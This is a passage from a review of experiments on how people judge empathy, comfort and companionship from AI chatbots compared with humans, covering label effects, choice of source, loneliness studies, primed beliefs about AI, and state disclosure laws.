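Osborne and Bailey's outside readers penalised AI heavily, while Böhm and colleagues' participants, who read about their own goals, did not mark down the advice at all. This comparison does not suggest that people penalise AI more when the problem is their own, but neither experiment tested that directly by randomly assigning people to read about their own problem or someone else's. Böhm and colleagues came closest by comparing goals that people chose with goals assigned at random. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.43 points for chosen goals and 0.30 for assigned ones. Among people with assigned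 goals, the penalty did not clearly depend on how relevant they found the goal, but the researchers could not rule out a small difference. The findings also may not apply to emotional support, since wanting to save more money is very different from needing comfort after a death.

The distinction between comfort and advice has a similar problem. Advice should suffer less from an AI label, because a tip on cutting down phone use works no matter who wrote it, whereas comfort may depend on somebody caring. That fits Böhm and colleagues' results but not those of Osborne and Bailey or of Reis and colleagues, who found penalties for advice too. The distinction may be too crude. A friend asking about a break-up probably wants sympathy along with suggestions, and people may care more about a writer's personal experience when the advice is about dating than when it is about saving money. Testing this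 would mean asking the same people to rate both kinds of message under both labels.

### Seeing one reply or two

Participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study saw the AI and human replies together, which makes differences in the writing easier to notice. A volunteer's short, kind reply may seem good on its own but worse next to a fuller one from GPT-4. Showing the replies together also makes the labels more noticeable, so this format could increase both the AI's advantage and the penalty for the AI label.

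The consumer research that Zehnle and colleagues pooled gives some support to the second half of this explanation. The average penalty was 0.38 when the same people judged both AI and humans, and 0.19 when different people judged each. But those experiments also differed in many other ways. A researcher could test the explanation directly for supportive replies by showing some participants one labelled reply and others both, using the same texts. None of the experiments in the table did this.

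### How good the human writer is

The quality of the human reply affects whether the AI does better, but it has much less influence on the label effect. Festor and colleagues directly tested whether the penalty depended on who had really written the text and, like Yin and colleagues and Ruben and colleagues, found no clear sign that it did.

AI's lead over human writers varies far more. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* pooled four studies and found that replies written with AI seemed more empathic than those from physicians alone by 1.02 standard deviations, with a wide plausible range of 0.44 to 1.60. A label effect of 0.3 would be far too small to reverse an average lead of that size. But these comparisons usually hide the author's identity. In *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, another meta-analysis, all but one of the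 studies reported that raters did not know who had written what, so they measured the writing and not the public's reaction to AI.

AI responses probably outscore human ones partly because they follow a formula. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted supportive language into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what someone said and validating their feelings. They suggest that language models score well because they consistently use a template that people like. People who know how to comfort a friend may leave out many of these tactics when writing to a stranger for a small payment.

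Even the trained writers in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' research were working outside their usual role. Crisis-line volunteers normally talk with callers and can ask them questions, but here they wrote a single reply to a written account. In a supplementary comparison, readers rated the volunteers' replies no more compassionate than those of the ordinary people picked for compassion. The research shows that GPT-4 can write a better short message than a crisis volunteer, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 would handle a crisis call better.

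AI doesn't always write better, either. Festor and colleagues cite an experiment by Shen and colleagues (2024) in which people found human-written stories more empathic than AI-written ones, whoever they thought had written them.

### What the question asks about

This explanation has the most direct evidence, because researchers can ask the same people several questions about the same text. Böhm and colleagues' participants rated the author lower when it was labelled as AI, but did not rate its advice lower. In Osborne and Bailey's experiment, the AI label lowered ratings of authenticity about twice as much as ratings of quality. The consumer research found a similar pattern, with an average penalty of 0.31 for feelings about AI and 0.11 for judgements about it. As in the experiments on comforting replies, the label seems to matter most when a question depends on who the author is.

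Small differences in wording can therefore change the result. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". This is close to asking whether the author is human, and emotional empathy was the only kind of empathy for which their label effect passed the strict test. In Ovsyannikova and colleagues' last experiment, where all the labels were true, GPT-4's replies scored well above the crisis volunteers' for caring (3.24 against 2.69 out of 5). The questions about caring covered things like expressing concern and offering support, and a reader can agree that a reply does this without believing that anyone felt concerned.

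AI labels may also have little effect on persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that messages changed people's minds about as much whether or not readers knew that AI had written them. An argument can be convincing whoever makes it, so this finding is weak evidence about whether people feel comforted.

Differences in what the studies measured don't fully explain their conflicting results. Osborne and Bailey found a penalty in ratings of quality, which readers can judge from the text, while Böhm and colleagues found none in a similar rating of content. The topic and the wording of the label may also explain the difference, but neither team varied them in a way that would show whether they do.

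### Newer models and more familiar users

Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to friendly AI writing and stopped holding it against the author. The consumer research provides some evidence of a long-term change, since the average penalty was 0.42 in experiments from 2015 to 2019 and 0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. But none of these experiments appeared later than 2023, so most of the change came before large numbers of people had confided in ChatGPT.

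Good experiences can also make people more open to AI. In Böhm and colleagues' final experiment, 1,004 people rated two pieces of advice without knowing that one was from ChatGPT. Some then learned which one ChatGPT had written. When choosing an adviser for a new problem, 32% of this group picked AI, compared with 23% of those who never found out. The increase came from people who had preferred ChatGPT's advice.

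When the experiments in the table were run and which models they used explain little of their disagreement. Böhm and colleagues collected their data in the first half of 2023 using GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model than GPT-4, and found no penalty for the advice. If the penalty were shrinking as models improved, they should have found one of the largest. Festor and colleagues and Ovsyannikova and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4, so the model cannot explain why their conclusions sound so different.

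Zhao's repeat of Rubin and colleagues' first study is a more direct check. It used a newer model and found no decline in the penalty for AI. But its participants were also much older, with a median age of 46.5, compared with an average of 28.4 in the original. If older people object more to an AI author, the age difference could have hidden a real decline.

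## What people choose, expect and then experience

In the experiments described so far, researchers mostly decided who would comfort each participant. In ordinary life, people in trouble choose between a chatbot and a friend before getting a reply from either, and they usually never learn what the one they didn't choose would have said.

In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht had participants repeatedly choose between empathy from a person and empathy from an AI. Each time, participants were given a painful situation, such as going to tell your father how much you care about him and finding that he has died in his sleep. They imagined themselves in it, wrote down three words for how they felt, and picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI". The labels were true. The human deck held replies that people had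 written in advance for that situation, and the AI deck held replies from ChatGPT. Participants then rated the reply on seven-point scales.

| Study | Participants | Human writers | Picks that went to the human | People who mostly picked AI | AI's lead in rated empathy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 adults online | Five student assistants | 57.1% | 25% | 0.89 (all ratings combined) |
| 2 | 196 students | Five student assistants | 57.8% | 16% | 0.83 |
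| 3 | 195 students | People picked for compassion, and crisis-line volunteers | 62.1% | 11% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 148 adults online, with their own experiences | Strangers online | 58.4% | 26% | 0.26 |

In all four studies, participants chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher. The last three studies also measured separately how heard participants felt, and the AI scored higher by similar margins.

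The third study took its replies from Ovsyannikova and colleagues. Their readers mostly preferred the AI's reply, even when both replies were correctly labeled. Wenger and colleagues' students had to choose a source before reading anything, and they mostly chose the human. People seem to choose a source based on their beliefs about it, but can be surprised by what they then read.

The first three studies used imaginary troubles, so in the fourth, people described six experiences of their own, good and bad, from work, relationships and personal goals. For each one, they said whether they wanted an empathetic reply from a human or an AI. These choices affected what they received, because the researchers had promised real replies to two of the six. One was picked at random from the experiences for which the person wanted a human reply, and the other from those for which they wanted an AI reply.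 A different stranger wrote each human reply, ChatGPT wrote the others, and 140 people came back later to read and rate them. The pattern was the same as before, though the AI's lead was much smaller than in the first two studies.

### How strong the preference is

A split of 58 to 42 is a mild preference. The preference might be stronger if people had a single real choice, because someone with 20 picks can try both decks out of curiosity.

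Chance alone could explain most of the cases in which people mostly picked AI, so these figures are not strong evidence that a minority prefers machines. If every student in the second study had a 58% chance of picking the human deck each time, about 17% would still have picked AI more often after 20 picks. The actual figure was 16%, so that study gives no sign of a separate group who preferred AI. In the fourth study, with only six picks each, chance would produce about 20%, and the actual figure was 26%. Some of that 26% probably did prefer AI for their own troubles, but many may not have.

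The same caution applies to the AI's higher ratings, because participants rated replies only from the source they had chosen. Thirteen students in the third study never picked AI, so they never rated one of its replies. In the fourth, about 20 of the 140 people who returned had wanted the same source every time and could not compare the two. The comparison was therefore likely to leave out people who strongly dislike sympathy from a machine. People may also have picked AI for the situations they thought it would handle well.

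The human writers were also a weak comparison. Each of the five assistants had written 40 replies to fictional people. When better writers replaced them, the AI's lead in empathy fell from 0.83 points to 0.18. The AI did not reliably beat the better writers on connection to the writer or on how authentic the reply felt. Wenger and colleagues also point out that nearly all their questions asked about positive qualities. If they had asked whether a reply was disturbing, the AI might have scored high on that too.

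Participants thought more effort had gone into the AI's replies, by 0.78 points on a five-point scale in the second study and 0.23 in the fourth. ChatGPT makes no effort in the ordinary sense, so participants may have answered as if a person had written the text.

### When people do not get the partner they chose

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which people recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and chose whether to tell an AI chatbot or another participant about it. To find out how people rate a partner they did not want, the researchers then assigned partners at random, regardless of these choices. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes, and everyone knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human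 listeners and the AI had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

Among the 944 people in the final analysis, those who had chosen AI and got it were the most satisfied, enjoyed the conversation most and rated their partner most empathetic. People who had wanted a human but got AI rated its empathy about the same as other participants rated that of their human listeners, but they were somewhat more satisfied than the people who had talked to a human, including those who had asked for one.

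Shi and colleagues had a language model grade the AI's messages for empathy, and the grades were the same whether or not the person had wanted an AI. The difference was in how people reacted to the messages. This qualifies Wenger and colleagues' result, because all of their AI ratings came from people who had just chosen AI.

Shi and colleagues assigned partners at random but could not assign preferences, so their results do not show that choosing AI makes its support better. People who choose AI presumably like it more to begin with, and might have rated it just as highly without being offered a choice. People who talked to a human gave similar ratings whether or not they had asked for one.

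Between 63% and 76% of participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments and an earlier survey chose the AI over a human. Their expectations may explain why. On average, participants expected a human to be more supportive (d = 0.43) but also more judgemental (d = 0.71). Those who chose the AI expected it to be far less judgemental than a person (d = 1.17), but not more supportive. Those who chose a human expected much more support from a person than from the AI (d = 1.40), and no more judgement.

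Shi and colleagues suspect that the prospect of a live conversation made people worry about being judged, whereas Wenger and colleagues offered only a single reply. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since participants in Wenger and colleagues' fourth study also revealed their own experiences to strangers and still tended to favour humans. Who counts as "a human" probably matters as much, because someone who prefers a chatbot to a stranger could still prefer a friend to the chatbot. In the experiments, the human was an unknown participant. In a separate trial by Shi and colleagues, the question specified only a "human", which could include a sister or a therapist, and more people preferred a human for personal matters.

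### Expected and actual relief

If people turn down chatbots because they expect little from them, it matters whether they are right. In an April 2023 experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict how lonely or connected they would feel after 15 minutes of an activity, then had them do it. Some talked to a chatbot called Jessie, which ran on GPT-3. Others talked to another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Another group talked to Jessie after being told that Jessie was a person, and the researchers analysed only the 37% who believed it. Lower scores in the table mean less loneliness.

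| Activity | People analysed | Expected | Felt afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 54 | 43.6 | 34.5 |
| Chatbot that people believed was human | 32 | 37.7 | 25.6 |
| Another person | 46 | 36.3 | 32.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 61.2 | 63.7 |

People felt less lonely after talking to the chatbot than they had expected (d = 0.47), while their predictions about talking to another person were roughly right. People underestimated the benefit of watching YouTube by almost as much (d = 0.43), and those who thought the chatbot was human also underestimated its benefit. The error may have less to do with prejudice against AI than with a general failure to foresee that a pleasant 15 minutes helps.

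The groups were small, and the researchers had excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for misunderstanding a question about the order of the tasks. The results held when they included those people. People's loneliness at that moment, measured separately, fell by about 7 points out of 100 after they talked to either the chatbot or a person, and did not clearly change after they watched YouTube.

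A year later the gap between prediction and experience had almost gone. De Freitas and colleagues had 314 people talk to a newer version of Jessie, built on GPT-4, for 15 minutes a day for a week. Another 246 people looked at a screenshot of the app and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each session. This second group predicted an average drop of 4.4 points, while the users reported a drop of 5.9. De Freitas and colleagues call this a significant underestimate, but their test treated each person's seven days of answers as if they came from seven people. They found no clear difference in another analysis that accounted for repeated answers from the same person. They suggest that ChatGPT's popularity had raised expectations since the earlier experiment. The two experiments also measured predictions differently, so their results are only roughly comparable.

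Shi and colleagues' experiments suggest that people still underestimate chatbots on emotional support. After five minutes with the AI, participants rated it as much more supportive than they had expected (d = 0.91). Those who had wanted a human now rated its support as highly as those who chose AI had rated it beforehand. Raveendhran and Foulk similarly found that AI exceeded expectations by more than human supporters did.

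Participants also misjudged people. Those who had chosen a human and got one received less support than they had expected (d = 0.38), but human listeners were much less judgemental than participants had feared (d = 1.02). Avoiding a person for fear of contempt may be as large a mistake as avoiding a chatbot because it seems cold. However, the human listeners were strangers in a study, with instructions to be kind.

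Some people may have low expectations because they are picturing a chatbot that isn't designed to be caring. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 1,381 people talked to one of three chatbots that used the same model with different instructions. People who talked to a caring companion scored 70.6 out of 100 for feeling heard, and their loneliness fell by 8.7 points. For those who talked to a formal assistant that gave only practical help, the figures were 24.9 and 2.1. A third chatbot, which handled only grammar, sums and unit conversion, did not reduce loneliness. People who have only used customer service bots may therefore be right that talking to one of those about loneliness would be useless, even if a caring chatbot could help.

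### When a machine is easier to talk to

Researchers were testing the expectation that machines do not judge before chatbots like ChatGPT existed. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues reported a study of health interviews conducted by an animated woman on a screen. She asked about sleep and other symptoms, nodded, and offered remarks such as "I'm sorry to hear that." The researchers told some participants that a computer controlled her, and others that she was controlled by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. Regardless of what participants were told, a person operated her in some interviews and software did in the rest.

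Participants who believed a computer was in control reported less fear of being judged than those who believed a person was (average scores of 16.5 and 18.6), and they made less effort to look good. Whether a computer or a person was actually in control affected neither. The paper reports a d of 0.75 for fear of judgement, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4, which is still as large as many of the label effects that favour humans. HealthExec's *Patients share more with virtual docs* reports that those who believed a computer was in control also showed sadness more intensely, and that observers rated them as more willing to disclose.

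The human in this experiment was an unseen stranger watching on a screen, and participants objected to being watched. One said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Few people would call that emotional support, so the study shows that a machine can be better than an unseen observer but provides little evidence about how a machine compares with a friend. The researchers also analysed only 154 of the 239 people they recruited. The people they left out included some who had not believed what they were told about the interviewer.

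A later experiment by Ho, Hancock and Miner came closer to ordinary support. As Ho describes in Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, participants typed to a partner about either their feelings or their schedule for the day. The partner was always a person, because chatbots of the time could not respond well enough, but the researchers told some participants it was a chatbot. Participants felt better and more understood after talking about their feelings than after talking about their schedules, and the difference was the same whether they believed their partner was a person or a chatbot. They also disclosed just as much when they thought they were talking to a chatbot.

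Believing the partner was a machine did not help in this experiment, but it did no detectable harm either. The experiment had 98 participants, according to *Replika in the Metaverse*, or about 49 for each belief. That gives a margin of error of roughly 0.4 either way on the effect size d, so the experiment could easily have missed a penalty of the size that Rubin and colleagues later found. Ho also wrote that the team's newer work had found that a chatbot partner did worse in some kinds of conversation.

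Recent tests with real chatbots have not repeated the 2014 result. In *Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots*, Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues (2025) had people talk to two chatbots that used the same language, but introduced one as human. People disclosed more to the supposed human. The study had only 22 participants, according to PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, so this is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the shorter answers that Kleinert and colleagues' students wrote when their partner was labelled as AI. Even so, those students' closeness to the supposed AI rose by about 1.0 on a nine-step scale during the conversation, compared with 1.2 for students who thought they were talking to a person.

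The experiments may disagree because participants were sharing different kinds of information. Health interviewers ask about facts that people are ashamed of, so a listener that cannot think less of them is an advantage. The students in the experiment by Kleinert and colleagues were swapping stories to get to know someone, and people have less reason to tell a long story to a partner that has no use for it. If so, a chatbot should do better with secrets than with small talk, but nobody has tested both with a current model in one experiment.

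A survey gives some support to the first half of this claim. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* (2026) found that the odds of having told an AI something deeply personal were about 11 times higher among people who saw it as non-human but felt that it followed their line of thought. The researchers warn that people who disclose a lot may have decided afterwards that the AI thinks as they do.

### Whether doubt fades with use

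After the five-minute conversations in Shi and colleagues' experiments, 70% of people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a human. Based on the group sizes, about 68% of the AI group had chosen AI in the first place, so their preference hardly changed. In the human group, the share choosing AI fell from 62% to 46%. Most of the difference therefore came from people who had found a stranger easier to talk to than they feared, although Shi and colleagues take it as evidence that exposure to AI draws people towards it. Without a third group that talked to nobody, it is hard to say how much either conversation changed people's preferences.

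Longer studies of older chatbots found that people came to like them less. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Croes and Antheunis in which participants had seven short conversations with a chatbot over three weeks. They liked it less and told it less as time went on. At the end they did not see it as a friend, so familiarity evidently does not reduce doubt if the chatbot is dull.

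The novelty seems to last longer with newer models. In De Freitas and colleagues' week-long experiment, loneliness fell most after the first session, then by a smaller, roughly constant amount after each of the six later sessions. People who only filled in a daily survey also grew less lonely over the week, so the chatbot explains little of the day-to-day trend. The drop within each session is better evidence that people were not tiring of the chatbot.

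In *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) followed 149 people for five weeks. They asked 89 of them to discuss personal matters with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini or Pi for at least ten minutes a day, while the other 60 carried on as usual. More than half of each group had previously used such chatbots less than once a week. By the end, average ratings of attachment to the AI had risen by 33 percentage points more in the active group than in the other, and average ratings of its empathy by 26 points more. The active users also felt more comfortable turning to an AI for personal help, social support and stress management, and talking to it about health.

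This is better evidence than a single survey of heavy users, because Chandra and colleagues measured attitudes before and after. However, they set out to recruit lonely people and told the active group to use the chatbot emotionally, suggesting, among other things, that they try to befriend it. About a quarter of those who started the study dropped out. Those who stayed knew what it was about, and some may have reported the attachment they thought the researchers were looking for.

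The largest trial, run with OpenAI's cooperation, followed 981 people for 28 days. Shi and colleagues report that participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. People's preferences for discussing personal issues moved towards AI and away from humans when the conversations turned personal, but not otherwise. Using a chatbot every day for practical tasks apparently does little to change people's minds about confiding in it. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot show how preferences would have changed in people who used no chatbot.

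Liking a chatbot more is not always good for the user. The trial's main report, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), also examined emotional dependence on the AI and time spent with other people. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* cites earlier findings that people who talked to a chatbot for longer were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, though loneliness may have led them to talk for longer.

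All of these participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot regularly. People who would refuse to do so for a month, even for money, never enter such trials, and nobody knows whether a month of use would change their minds.

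## Beliefs set before the conversation starts

People who open ChatGPT to talk about a bad day already know it is an AI, but they disagree about what an AI is like. Some expect a program that strings words together, and others expect something that, in its own way, wishes them well. To test whether these expectations matter, researchers can tell all participants that they will talk to an AI and randomly vary only the rest of the description.

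In the label experiments, by contrast, some participants thought a person had written the reply. A human label evokes everything readers associate with people, such as effort, shared experience and the risk of contempt. If everyone knows the partner is an AI, those associations can't explain a difference between groups. This design is also closer to ordinary life, since few people mistake ChatGPT for a person but many have read an advertisement or a news story about it. However, the design can't show how a chatbot compares with a human.

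### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues asked 310 people to try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that the researchers first split participants into three groups at random. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it meant well and cared about the user's well-being, and the third that it had malicious intentions and would try to deceive the user. About half of each group then talked to a GPT-3 chatbot, and the rest to a version of ELIZA.

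The table shows average ratings from 1 to 7, by the description that people had read.

| Rating | GPT-3, "no motives" | GPT-3, "manipulative" | GPT-3, "caring" | ELIZA, "no motives" | ELIZA, "manipulative" | ELIZA, "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| Empathetic | 4.15 | 3.88 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.96 |
| Effective at mental health advice | 3.65 | 3.58 | 4.52 | 1.24 | 1.09 | 1.26 |
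| Generally helpful | 4.24 | 4.50 | 4.96 | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.33 |

People who had read that GPT-3 cared rated it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at giving mental health advice. The caring description raised empathy ratings by 1.09 points over the "no motives" description, an effect size (d) of about 0.6. That is larger than the effects of 0.27 to 0.49 in the main label experiments, but each group here had only about 54 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0. The differences in general helpfulness were small enough to be due to chance.

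Describing the chatbot as manipulative lowered trust by 0.78 points compared with describing it as having "no motives", but hardly changed ratings of empathy or advice. Most skeptics probably already believe something close to "no motives" about chatbots. If so, hearing something worse would change their opinion little, while coming to believe that the chatbot cares could change it a good deal. Every group in the experiment received a description, though, so we can't tell how people would have rated the chatbot without one.

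### Who believed the descriptions

Many participants did not believe the warning that the chatbot was manipulative. MIT News reports that only 44% of those who read it thought the chatbot was malicious, while 88% of those who read the caring description thought it was empathetic and 79% of those who read the neutral one thought it was neutral. Liu suggested that the warning had made people more suspicious in general and so encouraged them "to form their own opinion".

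Even 44% is probably too high. Scientific American reported that a majority in all three groups had the experience the researchers had led them to expect, but the paper's supplement suggests that most GPT-3 users who had read that it was manipulative did not. The supplement doesn't give the number of people who reached each verdict, but their average ratings allow a good guess. An average of 16 whole-number ratings, for example, is always a multiple of one-sixteenth, and the averages for GPT-3 users who judged it manipulative all fit a group of 16. By the same method, 52 GPT-3 users had read that it was manipulative. Even if all 16 were among those 52, at most 31% believed what they had read.

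The supplement also implies that only 15 of ELIZA's 150 users thought it was caring, although 54 had read that it was, so the 88% figure can apply only to GPT-3. Of the 160 GPT-3 users, 78 judged it caring, including at least 24 who had read a different description. To persuade users, a description seems to need some support from the chatbot's behaviour. Good behaviour can also overcome an unfavourable description.

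That would explain why none of the descriptions clearly changed ELIZA's ratings for trust, empathy or effectiveness. The ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that the warning could hardly have lowered them, but the caring description could have raised them and didn't. Users in every group found ELIZA extremely repetitive, with average ratings above 6 out of 7. In half an hour of use, they evidently saw little that they could interpret as care.

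The choice of chatbot mattered more than how it was described. Among people told the chatbot had no motives, GPT-3 scored 2.66 points higher than ELIZA for empathy, more than twice the gain from describing GPT-3 as caring. Pataranutaporn told MIT News that "to some extent, the AI is the AI of the beholder," and these results roughly fit that qualified claim.

### How a belief could change the chatbot's replies

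A language model's replies depend on what the user writes, so a user's beliefs can lead the chatbot to behave in ways that seem to confirm them. Suppose two users receive the same opening message. One trusts the chatbot and writes, "Thanks, that helps. I've also been sleeping badly." The chatbot replies warmly and asks about the sleep. The other is suspicious and asks, "Why do you want to know?" The chatbot replies with a stiff explanation that sounds evasive.

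Pataranutaporn and his colleagues say they saw such a feedback loop. According to MIT News, conversations grew more positive over time if users believed the AI was empathetic and more negative if they thought it was malicious.

The detailed results support a negative feedback loop between user and chatbot better than a positive one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used two programs to score how positive or negative the wording of each message was. Among GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was manipulative, the users' messages and the chatbot's became more negative on both programs' scores. Among those who thought it was caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive, though the change was statistically significant on only one program's scores, and the users' own messages showed no trend. These users may have been friendlier from the start, but if each side were making the other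 warmer, both should have become more positive.

The researchers also grouped these conversations by what users thought of the chatbot afterwards, not by the description they had read. Someone whose conversation went badly for another reason might have decided that the chatbot was manipulative. The negative trend comes from only about 16 people and amounts to at most a tenth of a point over a typical conversation, on a scale from −1 to 1.

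ELIZA's conversations showed no clear trend, whether users thought it was caring or manipulative. This fits the idea of a loop between users' beliefs and a chatbot's replies, because a script has few ways to respond to a change in tone, but there are other possible explanations. Kleinert and colleagues provide better evidence that beliefs change what users write. Students in their study gave shorter answers when their conversation partner was randomly labeled as an AI. Nobody has yet shown that the chatbot's replies then get worse and confirm the original doubt.

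### Telling people that Replika has a mind

Skeptics often object that a chatbot has no mind, which is more basic than doubting its motives. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, Banks and Li (2026) tried to change this belief directly. They recruited 46 people at community fairs, shopping venues, campus centres and a museum. Most used language models every week, but only two regularly used an AI companion.

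Each participant read a description of "Jackie", a character the researchers had created on Replika, and then talked to it for 15 minutes about anything they liked. Half read that Jackie would reflect and respond thoughtfully, with a warm personality "based on their deep mind and emotion". The others read that Jackie would draw on a database to generate responses and would simulate social functions "without any mind or emotion behind it". Afterwards, participants rated Jackie's potential as a companion on "connective coordination" (feeling in step with the companion, with a sense of mutual presence and care) and "eudaimonic exchange" (feeling inspired, fulfilled or improved by it).

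The "mind" description raised ratings of connective coordination but did not clearly raise ratings of eudaimonic exchange. Banks and Li report a difference in connective coordination of 0.42 points on a seven-point scale, but that would be too small to be statistically significant with 23 people in each group. Their other figures imply averages of about 3.0 and 2.1, a gap about twice as large. Both averages are below the scale's midpoint of 4, so even people who had read about Jackie's deep mind and emotion mostly doubted that it could be this kind of companion.

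The sample was too small to show that the description affects one kind of companionship and not the other. The gap in eudaimonic exchange was about 0.3 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.9, so the true effect could be as large as the one on connective coordination. People who gave Jackie a high score on one also tended to give it a high score on the other (a correlation of 0.78), which makes the two even harder to tell apart.

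It is also doubtful whether the descriptions changed what people believed. As a manipulation check, a test of whether participants took in what they read, Banks and Li had planned to look for signs of mind in participants' written impressions of Jackie. But these were about equally common in both groups, and many participants said they couldn't tell. At the end of the session, 12 of the 23 people in the "mind" group agreed that Jackie was a warm, empathetic entity, compared with 6 of the 23 in the other group. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

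If the descriptions barely changed beliefs about Jackie's mind, something else in the wording may have raised the ratings. The "mind" version also described Jackie as having a warm personality and offering "meaningful social connections", which is close to what the questionnaire later asked about, so participants may have repeated the description in their answers. A fairer test would describe Jackie as equally warm in both versions and vary only whether it is said to have a mind.

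### The beliefs people brought with them

Before participants read about Jackie, Banks and Li asked them what mental abilities they thought AI in general had. On average, they rated AI's ability to think and plan at 4.2 out of 7 and its ability to feel at 2.3. Those who rated its ability to feel higher later saw more potential for connection with Jackie, while those who rated its ability to think and plan higher saw more potential for inspiration and fulfilment.

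Reis and colleagues found a similar link between attitudes and ratings but asked about attitudes afterwards. Banks and Li asked about beliefs before people talked to Jackie, so the conversation can't have produced them. But something else might explain the link, since people who enjoy new technology, for example, may both think AI is more capable and like any chatbot they try. Banks and Li decided on this analysis after the main one, and it included only 38 people.

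Banks and Li also tested whether well-being made a difference. The link between believing AI can think and expecting inspiration from Jackie seemed stronger among people who felt their lives had meaning, but this result, the most promising of eight exploratory tests, was not statistically significant. Loneliness had little or no influence. Banks and Li suggest that companion chatbots may mostly benefit people who are already doing well, though they measured what people thought Jackie could offer, not whether anyone benefited.

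### Do expectations change how people feel?

Someone can rate a chatbot as caring and still feel just as miserable afterwards, so expectations could change ratings without changing how much a conversation helps. In that case, skeptics lose little by being skeptical. But if expectations do change how much it helps, a skeptic may get less from the same chatbot than a believer does, and frightening news stories could make chatbots less useful to people who might otherwise have benefited.

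Medical researchers face a similar problem with placebos, treatments with no active ingredient. Patients often report feeling better after taking one, partly because they expect to improve, but also because many illnesses improve anyway and some patients want to please the doctor.

After the conversation, Pataranutaporn and colleagues had participants rate their frustration on a 20-point scale by asking how "insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed, and annoyed" they had been. According to the study's supplement, GPT-3 users who thought the chatbot was caring scored 4.8, compared with 8.3 for those who thought it had no motives. Believing that the chatbot cared may have reduced frustration, but a frustrating conversation could also have given people a reason to doubt that it cared.

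Comparing people by the description they were assigned avoids this problem, and most of the difference then disappears. Average frustration was 6.1 after the caring description, 7.3 after the "no motives" one and 6.3 after the manipulative one, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The caring description improved people's opinions of GPT-3 and led them to enjoy the conversation more, but it did not detectably change how stressed or discouraged they felt.

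ELIZA's users showed a different pattern. Frustration was highest among those who had read that the chatbot cared (14.4) and lowest among those who had read that it was manipulative (11.4). A promise of care may make a bad chatbot more annoying. However, this difference was one result among dozens and may not hold up.

Evidence from the label experiments is mixed as well. Rubin and colleagues found that participants felt slightly better when they believed a person had written the reply, while Ho, Hancock and Miner found no such benefit. Both teams changed participants' beliefs about who their partner was, and neither showed what happens when users merely expect more or less of an AI.

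### What a trial would have to measure

Expectations also complicate trials of support chatbots. When researchers give one group a chatbot and put another on a waiting list, only the first group knows it is getting help and expects to improve. If that group does better, some of the difference may come from this expectation rather than from anything the chatbot wrote. Skeptical participants could have the opposite effect and make a useful chatbot look less effective than it is.

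Researchers can ask participants beforehand how much they expect a chatbot to help, then check whether optimists improve more. But optimists may have milder problems, or may have done well with other kinds of help, so a positive result would be hard to interpret. Results from Banks and Li's measure of prior beliefs are similarly hard to interpret.

A stronger trial would assign both the chatbot and its description at random. Half the participants would use a support chatbot, and half would use a version that only makes small talk. In each group, some would read an encouraging description and others a plain one. Several weeks later, the researchers would measure distress with questions that don't mention the chatbot. If the encouraging description helped equally with both versions, it would be acting much like a placebo. If it helped only with the support chatbot, hopeful users might be confiding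 more or trying harder to follow its suggestions. If it changed only users' opinions of the chatbot, it would not have helped them.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues used a similar design, with two chatbots and three descriptions, but ran only one session. Their participants were also deciding whether to recommend the chatbot to a friend. Some discussed their own mental health, but others mostly tested what the chatbot could do, and hope can have little effect on people who aren't seeking help.

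### Notices that the law requires

American states have begun to shape some of these beliefs by law. As of September 2026, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, and all 12 require companies to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Nine of the laws take effect in 2027. The New York and California laws were the first to place special requirements on chatbots designed to simulate human relationships (Mondaq, *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*).

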